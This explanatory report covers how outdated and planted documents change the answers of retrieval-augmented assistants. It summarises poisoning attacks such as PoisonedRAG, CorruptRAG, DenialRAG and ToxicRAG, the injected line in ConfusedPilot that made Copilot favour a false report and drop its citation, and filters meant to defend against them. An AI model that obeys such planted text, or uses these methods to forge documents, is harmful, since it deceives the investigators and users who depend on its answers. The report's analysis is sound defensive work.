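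Finally, a language model may give the wrong answer even when it has the right documents, though the theory assumes that the right documents always produce the right answer. Bacellar gave the security results to GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, and asked whether each flaw had been repaired. All of them had, but with embedding search the model answered "not patched" for 39% of questions. With the two-stage method it still did so for 16%, although the results almost always included the repair note.

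### How outdated passages stay within reach

Even a perfect register does not help if the index has not been updated to match it. RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *ConfusedPilot*, measured this delay in Copilot for Microsoft 365, an assistant that answers from a company's files. They deleted a document from SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, and repeated the same question until the answer changed. Copilot kept using the deleted text for between 42 and 164 seconds, and cited it with a link that no longer worked. When they removed the information but kept the file, the delay reached 183 seconds.

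The cause was that Copilot updated its index of the files only at intervals. New documents also took time to affect answers. In the simplest of the study's attacks, a planted document took 74 seconds to change the answer with 100 genuine documents on the subject. With 500 genuine documents and 50 planted ones, the change took 406 seconds.

Most of the study concerned deliberate attacks. A false sales report did limited harm by itself, because Copilot presented it alongside the genuine report and linked to both. When the researchers added a line saying that it "trumps all other documents", Copilot used only the false report. Another added line made Copilot leave out the citation.

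The timings describe one product in 2024, with a few hundred documents. Microsoft may have changed its indexing since, and an in-house system may update only nightly or weekly. The method is more useful to a company than the timings, and anyone can repeat it in an afternoon with a harmless test document.

Slow updates are one of several ordinary ways for outdated text to reach an answer. In the invented plant they might look like this:

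| Cause | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Late synchronisation | Revision 7 takes effect on a Wednesday and the index updates on Sundays | The error disappears after the next update, so nobody can reproduce it |
| Passages left behind after deletion | An administrator deletes the file of revision 6 but not its passages in the index | The link is dead, or opens a page without the quoted sentence |
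| Copies in other places | A training slide on a shared drive still gives 72 hours | The citation opens a file that is not in the register, and the error survives every update |
| Drafts indexed by mistake | The index covers a folder where authors are proposing 36 hours for revision 8 | The answer matches no revision that the plant has approved |
| Cached answers | The software saved its March answer to a common question and reuses it | The same wording brings back 72 hours, while a rephrased question gets 48 |

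Outdated passages can stay active even when the software has a rule for replacing them. In Xu's design, a new passage replaces the old one with the same document and position number. If revision 6 had 60 passages and revision 7 has 55, that rule alone would leave the last five passages of revision 6 active. Those five could include a table of limits, since such tables are often in an appendix at the end.

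A related mistake is to index the whole document store, including the version history. *ContextNest* (2026) describes a test for this with six documents, each with an archived version that contradicts the published one on five facts, and one question for each of the 30 differences. A plant could build a similar test from its own archive.

Copies are probably the hardest to clear out, because the register does not list them. The database vendor Pinecone argues in *True, Relevant, and Wrong* that informal documents can outrank authoritative ones because they are often longer and more detailed. It gives no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible. A trainer's slide that explains in plain words how long the material is allowed to stand may well match a supervisor's question more closely than the formal sentence in the procedure.

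Xu added recent chat messages with wrong values to the policy collection. Plain ranking returned a superseded version for 25% of questions about current values when there were no messages, and for 47% when three-quarters of the topics had a message. Xu says the messages ranked first, but the measure counts only superseded policy versions, so the reason for the increase is unclear.

Apart from drafts and informal copies, these faults mostly involve documents that the company approved. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a study of the stored records that AI agents consult, points out that an organisation's own revoked policy passes every check on where it came from. The software also has to check whether a record is still current when it reads it. That check misses cached answers, because the software reuses them without reading the document again. To catch an outdated cached answer,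 the software would have to store the revision numbers with the answer and compare them with the register before each reuse.

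## How models answer when the retrieved document is out of date

If the language model receives revision 6 of the hold-time procedure because of a late index update or a forgotten copy, it will probably give a wrong answer. It may repeat the old limit, but it may also pick the current one if revision 7 is in the prompt too, or decline to answer. The result depends on which passages are in the prompt, how they are labeled and whether the model is instructed to follow them.

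### Current and outdated text side by side

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, made the first large-scale measurement of how outdated text affects RAG answers. They built their questions by comparing monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024:

1. A text-comparison program found 3.7 million pairs of sentences that differed from one month to the next.
2. Simple rules removed about three-quarters of the pairs, such as spelling corrections. A small language model then removed 86% of the rest because no fact had changed.
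3. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote a question for each remaining pair, with one answer from the old sentence and a contradictory one from the new sentence.
4. A language model checked the results and rejected unclear or inaccurate ones. When people reviewed 500 of the survivors, at least 98% passed on each criterion.

This left 96,124 questions. One is about who is Master of the Horse, for which the old answer is Lord de Mauley and the new one is Lord Ashton of Hyde.

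The researchers tested three open models on 10,000 of the questions and GPT-4o on 1,000. The prompt gave the current date and the date each document last changed, asked for an up-to-date answer, and allowed the reply "Unsure". For the results in the table below, the models received three passages per question. One held the current answer, and the other two were either both irrelevant or one irrelevant and one outdated. The replies not shown in the table were "Unsure".

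| Model | Right, no outdated passage | Right, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 81% | 4% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 67% | 5% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77% | 54% | 4% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 78% | 4% | 15% |

Ouyang and colleagues summarise the effect as a fall of at least 20% in performance. This figure refers to a score that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, rather than to the share of right answers. For Llama 3.1 70B, the score fell by 22 points, while the share of right answers fell by 12.

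How far scores fell also depended on the order of the passages. The table shows results with the passages sorted by similarity to the question. When the newest passage came first, the score of Llama 3.1 70B fell by only 9 points, so "at least 20%" is too strong. The same change made Qwen2.5 7B much worse. It answered 35% of questions wrongly with the newest passage first and 12% with the oldest first. A company that finds a good order for one model would have to test the order again after switching models.

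The outdated passage did the most harm when the current one was missing:

| Model | Wrong, no passages at all | Wrong, one outdated and one irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2% | 71% |

When given no passages, Qwen2.5 7B answered "Unsure" to 97% of the questions, so retrieving nothing would have been much safer than retrieving only the outdated text.

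All four models date from 2024, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The test was also easy in one respect. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that nearly all the competing passages in HoH are older than the right one. A model could get full marks by always choosing the newest document, a rule that fails for Batch B.

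### Correct answers overturned by one document

HoH doesn't show how many of the wrong answers the outdated passage caused, since a model might have got some of those questions wrong without it. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) separated errors caused by the passage from errors the model would have made anyway. They collected 317 cases in which official guidance or rules had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. Each case has a question, the formerly correct answer, the currently correct answer, and dated official sources. For example, medical guidance used to recommend beta-blockers routinely after certain heart attacks but no longer does.

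They count an answer as poisoned only if the model answers correctly without any document and then fails to do so after receiving the outdated one. The poisoning rate is

P = W / E

where E is the number of questions that the model answered correctly without a document, and W is how many of those it no longer answered correctly with the outdated one. This is narrower than stale-document poisoning in general, because it leaves out every question that the model could not have answered by itself.

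The document was a single line with a year and the old recommendation. In the neutral version, the prompt added no instruction about how to use it. In the other version, it told the model to follow the document wherever it conflicted with prior knowledge. The researchers also varied the label, calling the document either "retrieved" or "most current". These are the poisoning rates on medical questions for two small open models:

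| Label | Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B (51 questions) | Llama-3.1-8B (53 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | None | 37% | 30% |
| Most current | None | 61% | 34% |
| Retrieved | Follow the document | 75% | 66% |
| Most current | Follow the document | 76% | 66% |

The models lost about a third of their correct answers without any pressure, and the instruction roughly doubled that loss. This is awkward for anyone who builds a document assistant, because such instructions are commonly used to keep the model from mixing general knowledge into an answer about one company's procedure, which is a good purpose. The label is easier to fix. A template that prints "current procedure" above every passage, whatever its status, can do real harm with some models.

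With the instruction in place, Ahmed and colleagues tested four open models in all four fields. Rates ranged from 17% (Llama-3.1-70B on software) to 91% (the same model on medicine). Larger models were not consistently safer. In medicine, Llama-3.1-70B did worse than Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen2.5-72B did worse than Qwen2.5-7B.

Without documents, the April 2026 version of GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions in every field correctly. One outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine, 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. Ahmed and colleagues report these figures among the results for the "follow" instruction but do not say explicitly which prompt GPT-5.5 received. The safest reading is that the prompt told it to follow the document. If so, the 74 cases show that a strong model will follow an instruction to trust a bad document,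 but not how it would respond to a neutral prompt.

Six open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, also received the current document for all 87 medical questions, again with the instruction to follow it. Each model gave the current answer to 86 or 87 of them. With the document, each model correctly answered 97% to 100% of the questions it had not answered correctly without it. The models therefore used current documents very well, but they used outdated ones in much the same way. Telling a model to rely less on its documents would reduce its use of current ones as well as outdated ones.

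Asking models whether a document is outdated did not solve the problem either. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but it also labelled 39 of the 87 current ones that way. In separate prompts with the "follow" instruction, the outdated documents still overturned 35 of Llama's 53 correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B replied that it was uncertain about most of the outdated documents, and it also followed most of them.

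### One document on two dates

In another experiment, Ahmed and colleagues changed only the date of the question. They chose 50 cases in which official sources give the day the old guidance stopped applying. The model received the old document, the question and two possible answers, one old and one current. The prompt dated the question either before that day, when the old answer was right, or after it, when the current answer was right.

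The score is the share of old answers on the earlier date minus the share on the later date. A score of 1 means the model always gave the old answer while the document applied and never afterwards, and 0 means the date made no difference. One version of the prompt contained only dates. The other two also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, one in a sentence and the other in a small table.

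| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With dates only, Qwen2.5-72B switched from the old answer to the current one in 6 of 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 7. With a sentence giving the end of validity, Qwen switched in all 50 cases and Llama in 47. With a table giving the same information, both models switched in all 50.

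Dates alone did little because an issue date does not show when a document stopped applying. Guidance from 2015 may still apply in 2026. To switch answers, the model would have to remember from its training that something had replaced the guidance. Much of the weak result looks like missing information, because a careful person given the same document and the current date would not know whether it still applied either. Ahmed and colleagues instead treat the result as a failure to infer validity from dates.

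When the prompt states the date a document stops being valid, the model only has to compare two dates, which the large models do almost perfectly. The two small models still switched in a minority of cases despite having the same information, so better labels alone would not make them dependable.

Measurements inside the large models fit this explanation. As a model processes a prompt, it computes numbers at each word. Ahmed and colleagues used one prompt in which the document still applied and another in which it did not, and copied the numbers at the question's date from the first into the second. In Qwen2.5-72B, this changed the difference between the two answers' scores by 23.08 logits (the raw units in which a model scores possible next words), almost the entire difference between the prompts. Copying the numbers at the document's own date changed it by only 0.04.

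Some of the components involved also contributed to ordinary date comparisons and to decisions about numerical thresholds unrelated to time. The models seem to compare one value with another, so the prompt has to contain both. This part of the study used only 20 questions per model, all chosen because the model already switched correctly on them.

### Moving newer documents up the list

If dates help the model so little, the search software might make better use of them. Ahmed and colleagues built a collection with one current and two outdated documents for each question and rescored the top four search results with a fixed formula:

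score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 (if the text states that it replaces something)

They tested the formula on medical and legal questions with Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o. With correct dates, it lowered the rate of poisoned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points compared with plain search, and three of the four reductions were statistically significant. But the rate under plain search was 61% to 70%, so more than half of the answers were still poisoned. Without dates, the change ranged from a 4-point fall to a 1-point rise. With wrong dates, the formula never chose the current document and did worse than plain search.

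The gain is probably modest partly because the formula measures recency only by year and scales it across the whole collection. In a collection that runs from 2000 to 2026, a document from 2024 gets a recency of 0.92 and one from 2026 gets 1. The formula halves these values, so the newer document leads by 0.04, which a small difference in similarity can cancel. Two revisions from the same year get the same recency. A plant could do better with exact dates, though not for Batch B, which needs the older revision.

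### Tests on newer models

The best recent evidence is more encouraging. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 from October 2026. Each prompt contained an older and a newer revision of the same text, each with its revision date, and asked about a date later than both. The texts included 128 invented records, such as one about a fictional company that had moved its headquarters. These records are a good stand-in for a private procedure because no model can have learned them in training.

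At the high reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both gave the newer answer for every invented record. At the low setting, GPT-6 Astra still scored at least 99.6%, while Claude Fable 5.1 dropped to 86% under one arrangement of the dates, mainly because the strict marking rejected its longer answers. Only one of its 256 answers in that arrangement gave the old value alone. On 128 real Wikipedia pages, the two models gave only the old answer in about 1% to 2% of cases.

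The study mainly examined how collection dates can mislead weaker models. Each revision also carried a collection date, the day on which software had fetched that copy. Fetching an old page again does not make its contents newer. In one test, Oh and colleagues gave the older revision the collection date that matched the question and the newer revision the next day's date. Compared with the opposite assignment, this reduced the accuracy of five open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-72B, Phi-4, Mistral Small and Qwen3.5-35B) on the invented records by 92 to 96 percentage points. The losses were smaller on the Wikipedia pages, but telling the models to ignore the collection date hardly reduced them.

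A plant could mislead a model this way by accident. If someone rescans revision 6 in May 2026 and the software prints "added to index: May 2026" above the passage, a weaker model may treat the old limit as the latest one. The simple remedy is to leave indexing dates out of the prompt.

Conflicting documents still cause fairly recent models to make mistakes on harder questions. Hu and colleagues traced the failures of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro when the models used live web search to answer questions about fast-changing facts. In the most common failure, the model had the information it needed, but other pages led it to a wrong answer. These questions require several steps of reasoning, so they are harder than looking up one hold time.

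Regulatory texts are closer to controlled documents. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) used 644 official customs documents from Bangladesh, in which amendments state what they replace and when the change takes effect. It tested nine models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Even with the right source documents in the prompt, the best model, GPT-5.2, averaged 68% over eight tasks.

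The lowest scores came in a task where the prompt confidently stated the wrong version. Even with the right documents also present, the best model, Kimi-K2.5, got only 28% of answers fully correct. This figure is not an estimate for a factory, because the task had only 116 questions and an answer also needed every date right. But a supervisor can easily create the same situation by typing "The limit is 72 hours, so was Batch A all right?" when that limit has been superseded, even if the search software returns no outdated documents.

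### The hold-time question in three prompts

None of these studies used a private manufacturing procedure, so the application to the invented plant is an inference. Suppose revision 6 carries the date 5 February 2024 and took effect on 1 March 2024, while revision 7 carries its approval date of 12 March 2026 and took effect on 1 April. An investigator asks about Batch A, held on 10 April 2026. If the search finds only the old revision, the prompt might read:

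> Hold-time procedure, revision 6, dated 5 February 2024: "The intermediate may stand for no more than 72 hours before the next step."
>
> Answer only from the passage above. What was the maximum hold time on 10 April 2026?

The model will almost certainly answer 72 hours. In the medical tests, a model often followed the outdated document even though it contradicted what the model had learned in training. Here the hold time is private, so the model has no such knowledge of it. Under Ahmed and colleagues' definition, the question would not be counted, because no model could answer it correctly without the document.

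The closest support comes from Oh and colleagues, who gave their five open models just one revision of an invented record. The models repeated its value in 93% to 100% of cases. That revision was the newer one, but nothing in the prompt distinguished it from an outdated one. They did not test the older revision alone on these models, GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. A stronger model might usefully warn that a procedure from 2024 may have changed, but it could not supply the 48-hour limit.

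If the search finds both revisions, the prompt might read:

> Hold-time procedure, revision 6, dated 5 February 2024: "The intermediate may stand for no more than 72 hours before the next step."
>
> Hold-time procedure, revision 7, dated 12 March 2026: "The intermediate may stand for no more than 48 hours before the next step."
>
> Answer only from the passages above. What was the maximum hold time on 10 April 2026?

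For Batch A, the document with the newest date contains the right answer. The results for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 suggest that comparable models would nearly always answer "48 hours", while the older models in HoH would make noticeably more mistakes.

If the investigator asks about batch B, the date in the question changes to 20 March. Both documents existed by that day, and the later one gives 48 hours. The right answer is still 72 hours, but no model can reliably work this out because the prompt doesn't give the effective date of revision 7.

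Models also tend to apply the newer rule when a case depends on the older one. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tested whether nine language models could determine from the facts of a legal case which version of the law applied. Each model was right in more than 70% of the cases under the newer law but in fewer than 25% of those under the older law. Oh and colleagues found a similar problem with Wikipedia revisions. With both the earlier and later revisions in the prompt, the five open models they tested correctly answered 34% to 56% of questions about the earlier date. Giving the models only the latest revision available on that date raised their accuracy by 15 to 31 percentage points.

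The remaining form of the prompt states when each revision was in force:

> Hold-time procedure, revision 6, in force from 1 March 2024 to 31 March 2026, replaced by revision 7: "The intermediate may stand for no more than 72 hours before the next step."
>
> Hold-time procedure, revision 7, in force from 1 April 2026, not replaced as of 4 May 2026: "The intermediate may stand for no more than 48 hours before the next step."
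>
> Answer only from a passage in force on the date in question. If there is none, reply that the limit is not available. What was the maximum hold time on 20 March 2026?

The model now only has to find the period that contains 20 March, and the same prompt works for Batch A with the date changed. The 47 to 50 correct switches out of 50 in Ahmed and colleagues' test are good reason to expect a large model to manage this, but they do not prove it, because the test differed in two ways. The prompt contained only the old document, and the model chose between two answers supplied by the researchers, so it could pick the current answer by ruling out the old one. An assistant that finds only revision 6 has no second answer to choose, so its prompt needs to permit "not available".

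Stating the validity period therefore helps even when the search misses revision 7. If the search returns only a passage from revision 6, the label "in force to 31 March 2026" gives the model a reason to decline the question about Batch A, unlike an issue date alone. But the model cannot independently check the period. If someone wrongly enters 30 April as the last day of revision 6, a model that follows the labels perfectly will report 72 hours for Batch A.

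## How planted or altered documents change an answer, and what content filters catch

A label may have a wrong date by mistake, or because someone wants the assistant to answer 72 hours, the old limit. Batch A stood for 60 hours, so a supervisor who doesn't want to report a deviation has a reason to want that limit back. In experiments, one short text is often enough to change an answer. Researchers have proposed many filters against such texts, and some work well in tests. But most filters judge a passage by its wording, its ranking or its agreement with other passages, and a genuine superseded procedure does well on all three.

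### What an attacker can write to

The attacker does not need access to the language model. It is enough to get text into a place that the indexing software reads. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, mention an insider who adds text to a company's private database. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, add material that a company imports from third parties. In the invented plant, the possible attackers might look like this:

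| Attacker | Can change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Employee with ordinary access | Shared drives, team sites, deviation reports | Saves a memo that extends the limit to 72 hours |
| Document author or controller | Drafts and, in a weakly controlled system, released files | Changes 48 to 72 in the file of revision 7 |
| Index administrator | Passages and labels in the index | Changes the limit in the indexed passage and leaves the file alone |
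| Supplier or contractor | Manuals, specifications and reports that the plant imports | Sends an equipment manual that recommends 72-hour holds |
| Outsider with a stolen account | Whatever the account's owner can change | Any of the above |

Altering revision 7 of the procedure replaces the genuine passage, so the false text doesn't have to compete with it for a place in the search results, as a forged memo would. Nearly all the published experiments add texts without changing existing ones, so they are better evidence about the memo than about the altered procedure. The alteration should work at least as well, because it removes the correct limit from the document that ought to contain it.

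Research on defences often considers attackers other than a dishonest employee. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 118 papers on protecting RAG systems from poisoning, data leaks and other harms. The attacker is an outsider with no view of the system's internals in 47 of them, someone who can write to the collection in 39, and an authorised user in only 16. A dishonest employee fits both of the last two descriptions, and can add a document, ask the assistant the question and see whether the answer has changed.

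### Getting retrieved and getting believed

Zou and colleagues showed how few texts an attack needs. Their attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, cannot read the collection and cannot query the language model. A planted text then has to meet two conditions:

1. **Retrieval.** The text must be among the k passages that the search returns for the question.
2. **Generation.** The model must give the chosen answer when it receives that text as its only context.

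The researchers wrote each text in two parts, one for each condition. The retrieval part is easier than it sounds, because formal procedures are not written to resemble questions, and a text that is written that way will often rank above them. In the two-number example used earlier, a memo at (0.65, 0.76) would score 0.998 against the supervisor's question and rank ahead of both revisions, which scored about 0.96.

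Researchers usually measure these attacks by their success rate, the share of targeted questions to which the system gives the attacker's answer. Zou and colleagues tested their attack on three public question sets widely used in this research. Natural Questions contains real search queries with answers in Wikipedia, HotpotQA contains questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia page, and MS MARCO contains web searches. When they planted five texts per targeted question among the 2,681,468 genuine texts for Natural Questions, the attack succeeded on 97% of the targets. The main figure the paper highlights is a 90% success rate in collections of millions of texts.

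The size of the collection gave little protection because a planted text competes only with passages on the same subject. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, looked at the top five results for 50 Natural Questions queries without any attack and found that most queries had fewer than three relevant passages. Five planted texts can therefore easily outnumber the correct ones, and Zhang and colleagues argue that the original attack depends on this.

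### From five texts to one

Planting five texts takes more work than planting one and is more likely to attract attention. Several later attacks use a single text per question and rely on its content to outweigh the correct passages.

CorruptRAG, an attack by Zhang and colleagues, presents the correct answer as outdated and the wrong one as the latest information, exploiting language models' tendency to trust recent sources. Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) designed the text in *One Shot Dominance* for questions that involve several linked facts. It supports the wrong answer with a chain of invented evidence and references to authorities. DenialRAG names the correct answer, gives a reason for rejecting it and then states the wrong one. Earlier attackers tended to avoid mentioning the correct answer, in case this reminded the model of what it had learned in training.

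Zhurekbay and colleagues compared these attacks on 100 questions from each of the three public sets. They kept only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack, and planted one text for each. These are the attack success rates, averaged over the three sets:

| Attack | Content of the planted text | Mistral-7B | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, one text | The wrong answer, stated as fact | 67% | 54% | 41% |
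| One Shot Dominance | Invented evidence and authorities | 85% | 63% | 38% |
| CorruptRAG | The correct answer described as outdated | 77% | 84% | 79% |
| DenialRAG | The correct answer named and explained away | 90% | 69% | 40% |

Most of the attacks are much less effective on GPT-5.5, but CorruptRAG retains most of its effect. This is a problem for document control, where a notice that an old value no longer applies is the normal way to announce a change. A model that ignored such notices would give outdated answers after every revision. In a test on building regulations, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) found that the system repeated fabricated amendment notices in every case.

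The denial matters a good deal in DenialRAG. When Zhurekbay and colleagues removed it and left only the wrong answer with its supporting detail, the average success rate across four models fell by 17 percentage points. The percentages in the table probably overstate the danger somewhat, because the researchers counted an attack as successful if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the reply, even if the reply mentioned it only to reject it.

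*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of a false update. The planted text acknowledges the old answer, describes invented events that supposedly overturned it, and claims that several authorities now agree on the new one. The attack succeeded on 61% to 91% of questions, depending on the question set and the model, and scored 0 to 11 points higher than the best competing attack. All four target models were small, and the document collections were tiny. For Natural Questions, the researchers indexed 115 to 127 genuine passages for 100 questions, compared with 2.7 million in the full set, so the planted text had little competition in retrieval.

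### How the design of the system changes the risk

Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, varied the parts of a RAG system one by one and in combination, 432 combinations in all. They compared keyword search, embedding search and a search that follows links between related documents. They also varied the number of passages retrieved, the length of the passages, the language model, and whether the system searched one or two databases. A regression then estimated how much each choice changed the attack success rate:

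| Change | Estimated effect on attack success |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B instead of Llama 4 Scout | 17 points higher |
| Link-based search instead of keyword search | 14 points lower |
| Embedding search instead of keyword search | 7 points lower |
| Planted texts in both databases instead of one | 6 points higher |
| A second, clean copy of the database | 4 points lower |

Llama 4 Scout did better partly because it declined to answer more often. A planted text was about 4 points more likely to be in the results when the system retrieved three passages instead of two, and 9 points more likely when it retrieved five instead of two. Passage length and overlap made little difference within the narrow range tested.

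The advantage of embedding search may not hold in practice, because the planted texts opened with a sentence that contained the test question, which made them easy to find by keyword search. An attacker who expected embedding search would have no reason to write that way.

The result on copies is the most useful one for a plant. A memo saved in two indexed folders is more likely to change the answer than a memo saved in one, and an extra clean copy of the right document helps a little. But a plant that spreads copies of revision 7 to outweigh false documents will have to find and remove all of them when revision 8 takes effect.

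### Screening documents before they enter the index

The earliest point to stop a planted text is admission, when the software reads a new file. Many systems add files continuously, and if the checks are slow, a text can appear in search results before they finish. Xu (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, tested making new text searchable at once but hiding it if its check missed a deadline. With a backlog of checks, the deadline cut the median number of poisoned retrievals from 34 to 7. Checking all text before making it searchable avoided exposing unchecked text entirely, but clean text then took 6.3 seconds to become searchable instead of 3 milliseconds.

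That delay might matter for news or chat messages, but it is easy to accept for controlled documents, since weeks may pass between approval and the effective date. Deciding what to check is harder. Xu's protocol limits how long unchecked text is visible, but it cannot help if the check passes a false document.

Filters that check a document's content can miss planted documents. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) examines admission filters that look for unusual geometry in the embeddings, such as a passage that ranks highly for a great many different questions. Such a filter works against a single broad attack, but the study finds that planted documents that work together defeat it and any other filter that compares a new document only with other documents and a set of test questions. A forged hold-time memo may get past the filter on its own, because it has to rank for only one question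 and so would not look unusual. The study notes that accepting documents only from vetted sources avoids this limit, because that check depends on who supplied the text. It adds that open collections usually have no way to establish who did. A regulated company, however, already records who approves its procedures.

Published success rates for content filters can also be too high. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) examines how researchers built the planted texts in 21 evaluations of defences. In some evaluations, including those of TriShieldRAG and SeCon-RAG, each planted text contained the test question word for word. A filter can do well on such a test by spotting the repeated question, which a real attacker could leave out.

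### Filtering the passages after retrieval

Other defences leave the collection alone and examine the passages that the search returns. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, built a filter with three checks:

- **Clustering.** A second embedding model, different from the one used for search, groups the retrieved passages by similarity. The filter keeps the largest group.
- **Structure.** The filter drops passages whose opening words nearly repeat the question.
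- **Consistency.** A language model answers the question from memory, and the filter drops passages that clearly contradict this answer without evidence of a legitimate update. By default this check runs only when the other two disagree.

With five planted texts per question and 50 retrieved passages, the first two checks reduced attack success from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS MARCO. Most of the improvement came from the structure check, which alone reduced attack success to 4% on Natural Questions. When the researchers rephrased the repeated question in the planted texts, the structure check caught almost none of them and they still ranked highly. Attack success with the first two checks was then 32%. Running the consistency check every time reduced this to 15% but took 16 to 19 seconds per question.

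Clustering also needs many passages. With only five, attacks succeeded 85% to 93% of the time despite the filter, because the groups were too small to be reliable. But Pereira and colleagues found that retrieving more passages raises the chance of including a planted one. A narrow question about one company's hold time may also have fewer than ten relevant passages to cluster.

### Answering from each passage separately

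A system can keep all the retrieved passages but prevent each one from influencing how the model reads the others. RobustRAG, an established defence of this kind, has the model answer from each passage or small group of passages separately, then combines the answers. This method can guarantee a correct result as long as the number of corrupted passages stays below a limit.

Against one planted text this works well. In Zhurekbay and colleagues' tests on GPT-5.2, it reduced CorruptRAG's average success from 84% to 22%. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldRAG*, tested what happens as the number of planted documents grows. They mixed texts from three attack methods and retrieved five passages per question. These are the attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA:

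| Planted documents per question | No defence | RobustRAG | ShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 22% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 28% | 8% |
| 3 | 64% | 43% | 10% |
| 4 | 78% | 73% | 12% |
| 5 | 88% | 84% | 14% |

With four or five planted documents, RobustRAG was barely better than no defence. When there was no attack, it was less accurate than the ordinary system, with 43% of answers right compared with 55%.

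### Searching again before answering

With ShieldRAG, the defence in the last column, the model produces one candidate answer from each passage found in the first search. The software then runs a new search for each candidate, leaving out the passages it has already used, and the model answers from the new evidence and its own knowledge. The attack's success rate rises only slowly because repeated copies of one claim have less chance to dominate.

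A determined attacker can weaken the filter's protection. When Wei and colleagues let an attacker who knew the filter's thresholds rewrite the planted texts up to five times per question, attack success on HotpotQA rose from 20% to 25%. Part of the protection also comes from the model's own knowledge. With five planted documents, removing the step that uses this knowledge raised attack success from 14% to 21% and lowered the share of right answers from 57% to 50%.

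In *Socrates-RAG*, Zhao, Zou and Liu (2026) tested a similar idea on 48 small invented worlds of archives, vaults and storage rules, so no model could have learned the facts beforehand. In each world, the first search returned a provisional notice and several coordinated pages that supported the same false answer, while the official record was elsewhere in the collection. Their system identifies which missing fact would settle the question and searches for it. It answered 45 of 48 questions correctly, compared with 38 for a system that wrote ordinary follow-up searches. The whole gain came from questions that needed two steps, where the first search revealed what the second should look for.

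On the same questions, RobustRAG gave a wrong answer in all 48 cases. TrustRAG, which filters suspicious groups of passages and compares the rest with the model's knowledge, gave a wrong answer in 24 and declined to answer in the other 24. Neither system could have answered correctly, because the passages they received did not include the deciding record. RobustRAG could have declined to answer, but it did not because the copies it received all agreed.

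Zhao and colleagues' system releases an answer only if its sources include a controlling official record. This rule is much closer to how a quality unit reasons than a vote among passages would be. However, the software recognises the official record from its text, and the researchers did not test planted pages designed to get past this rule. A good forgery of an official record might therefore pass.

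### What attack success rates hide

A defence can stop some attacks and cause new errors elsewhere, and the attack success rate alone may not show this. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, therefore recorded four answers to each question: with and without planted texts, and with and without the defence. They define

N = P − J

where P is the share of questions on which the defence removes the attacker's answer, J is the share on which it introduces the attacker's answer, and N is the net reduction.

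On 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted text each, their version of TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 replies and introduced it into 20 others. So P and J were both 20%, N was zero, and 60 replies contained the attacker's answer with or without the defence. Reporting only the 20 prevented cases would have made the defence look useful.

But when the researchers read the 40 changed replies, they found that 16 of the 20 prevented cases were genuine, compared with only 6 of the 20 introduced cases. In the other 14 introduced cases, the model had mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it. An automatic count of matching words would classify "a memo gives 72 hours, but revision 7 sets the limit at 48" as a successful attack, although an investigator needs to see that discrepancy.

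Dahal and Xiong rescored all 100 replies with a language model that judged whether each reply endorsed the false answer. By this measure the defence helped, with 11 endorsements compared with 35 without it. A simple instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised endorsements from 35 to 61. On ordinary questions without an attack, the judge could not determine whether TrustRAG's reply was correct in 147 of 200 cases, so it remains unclear how much the defence reduces usefulness. The tests used adapted versions of the published defences, which may differ from the originals.

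The study also tested detectors that make the system decline to answer when the search scores are unusual. Two of these detectors caught 59 of the 60 HotpotQA replies that contained the attacker's answer when one text was planted, but none of 96 when five were planted. This is probably because a single planted text stands out from the genuine passages, while five fill the whole list of search results and resemble one another.

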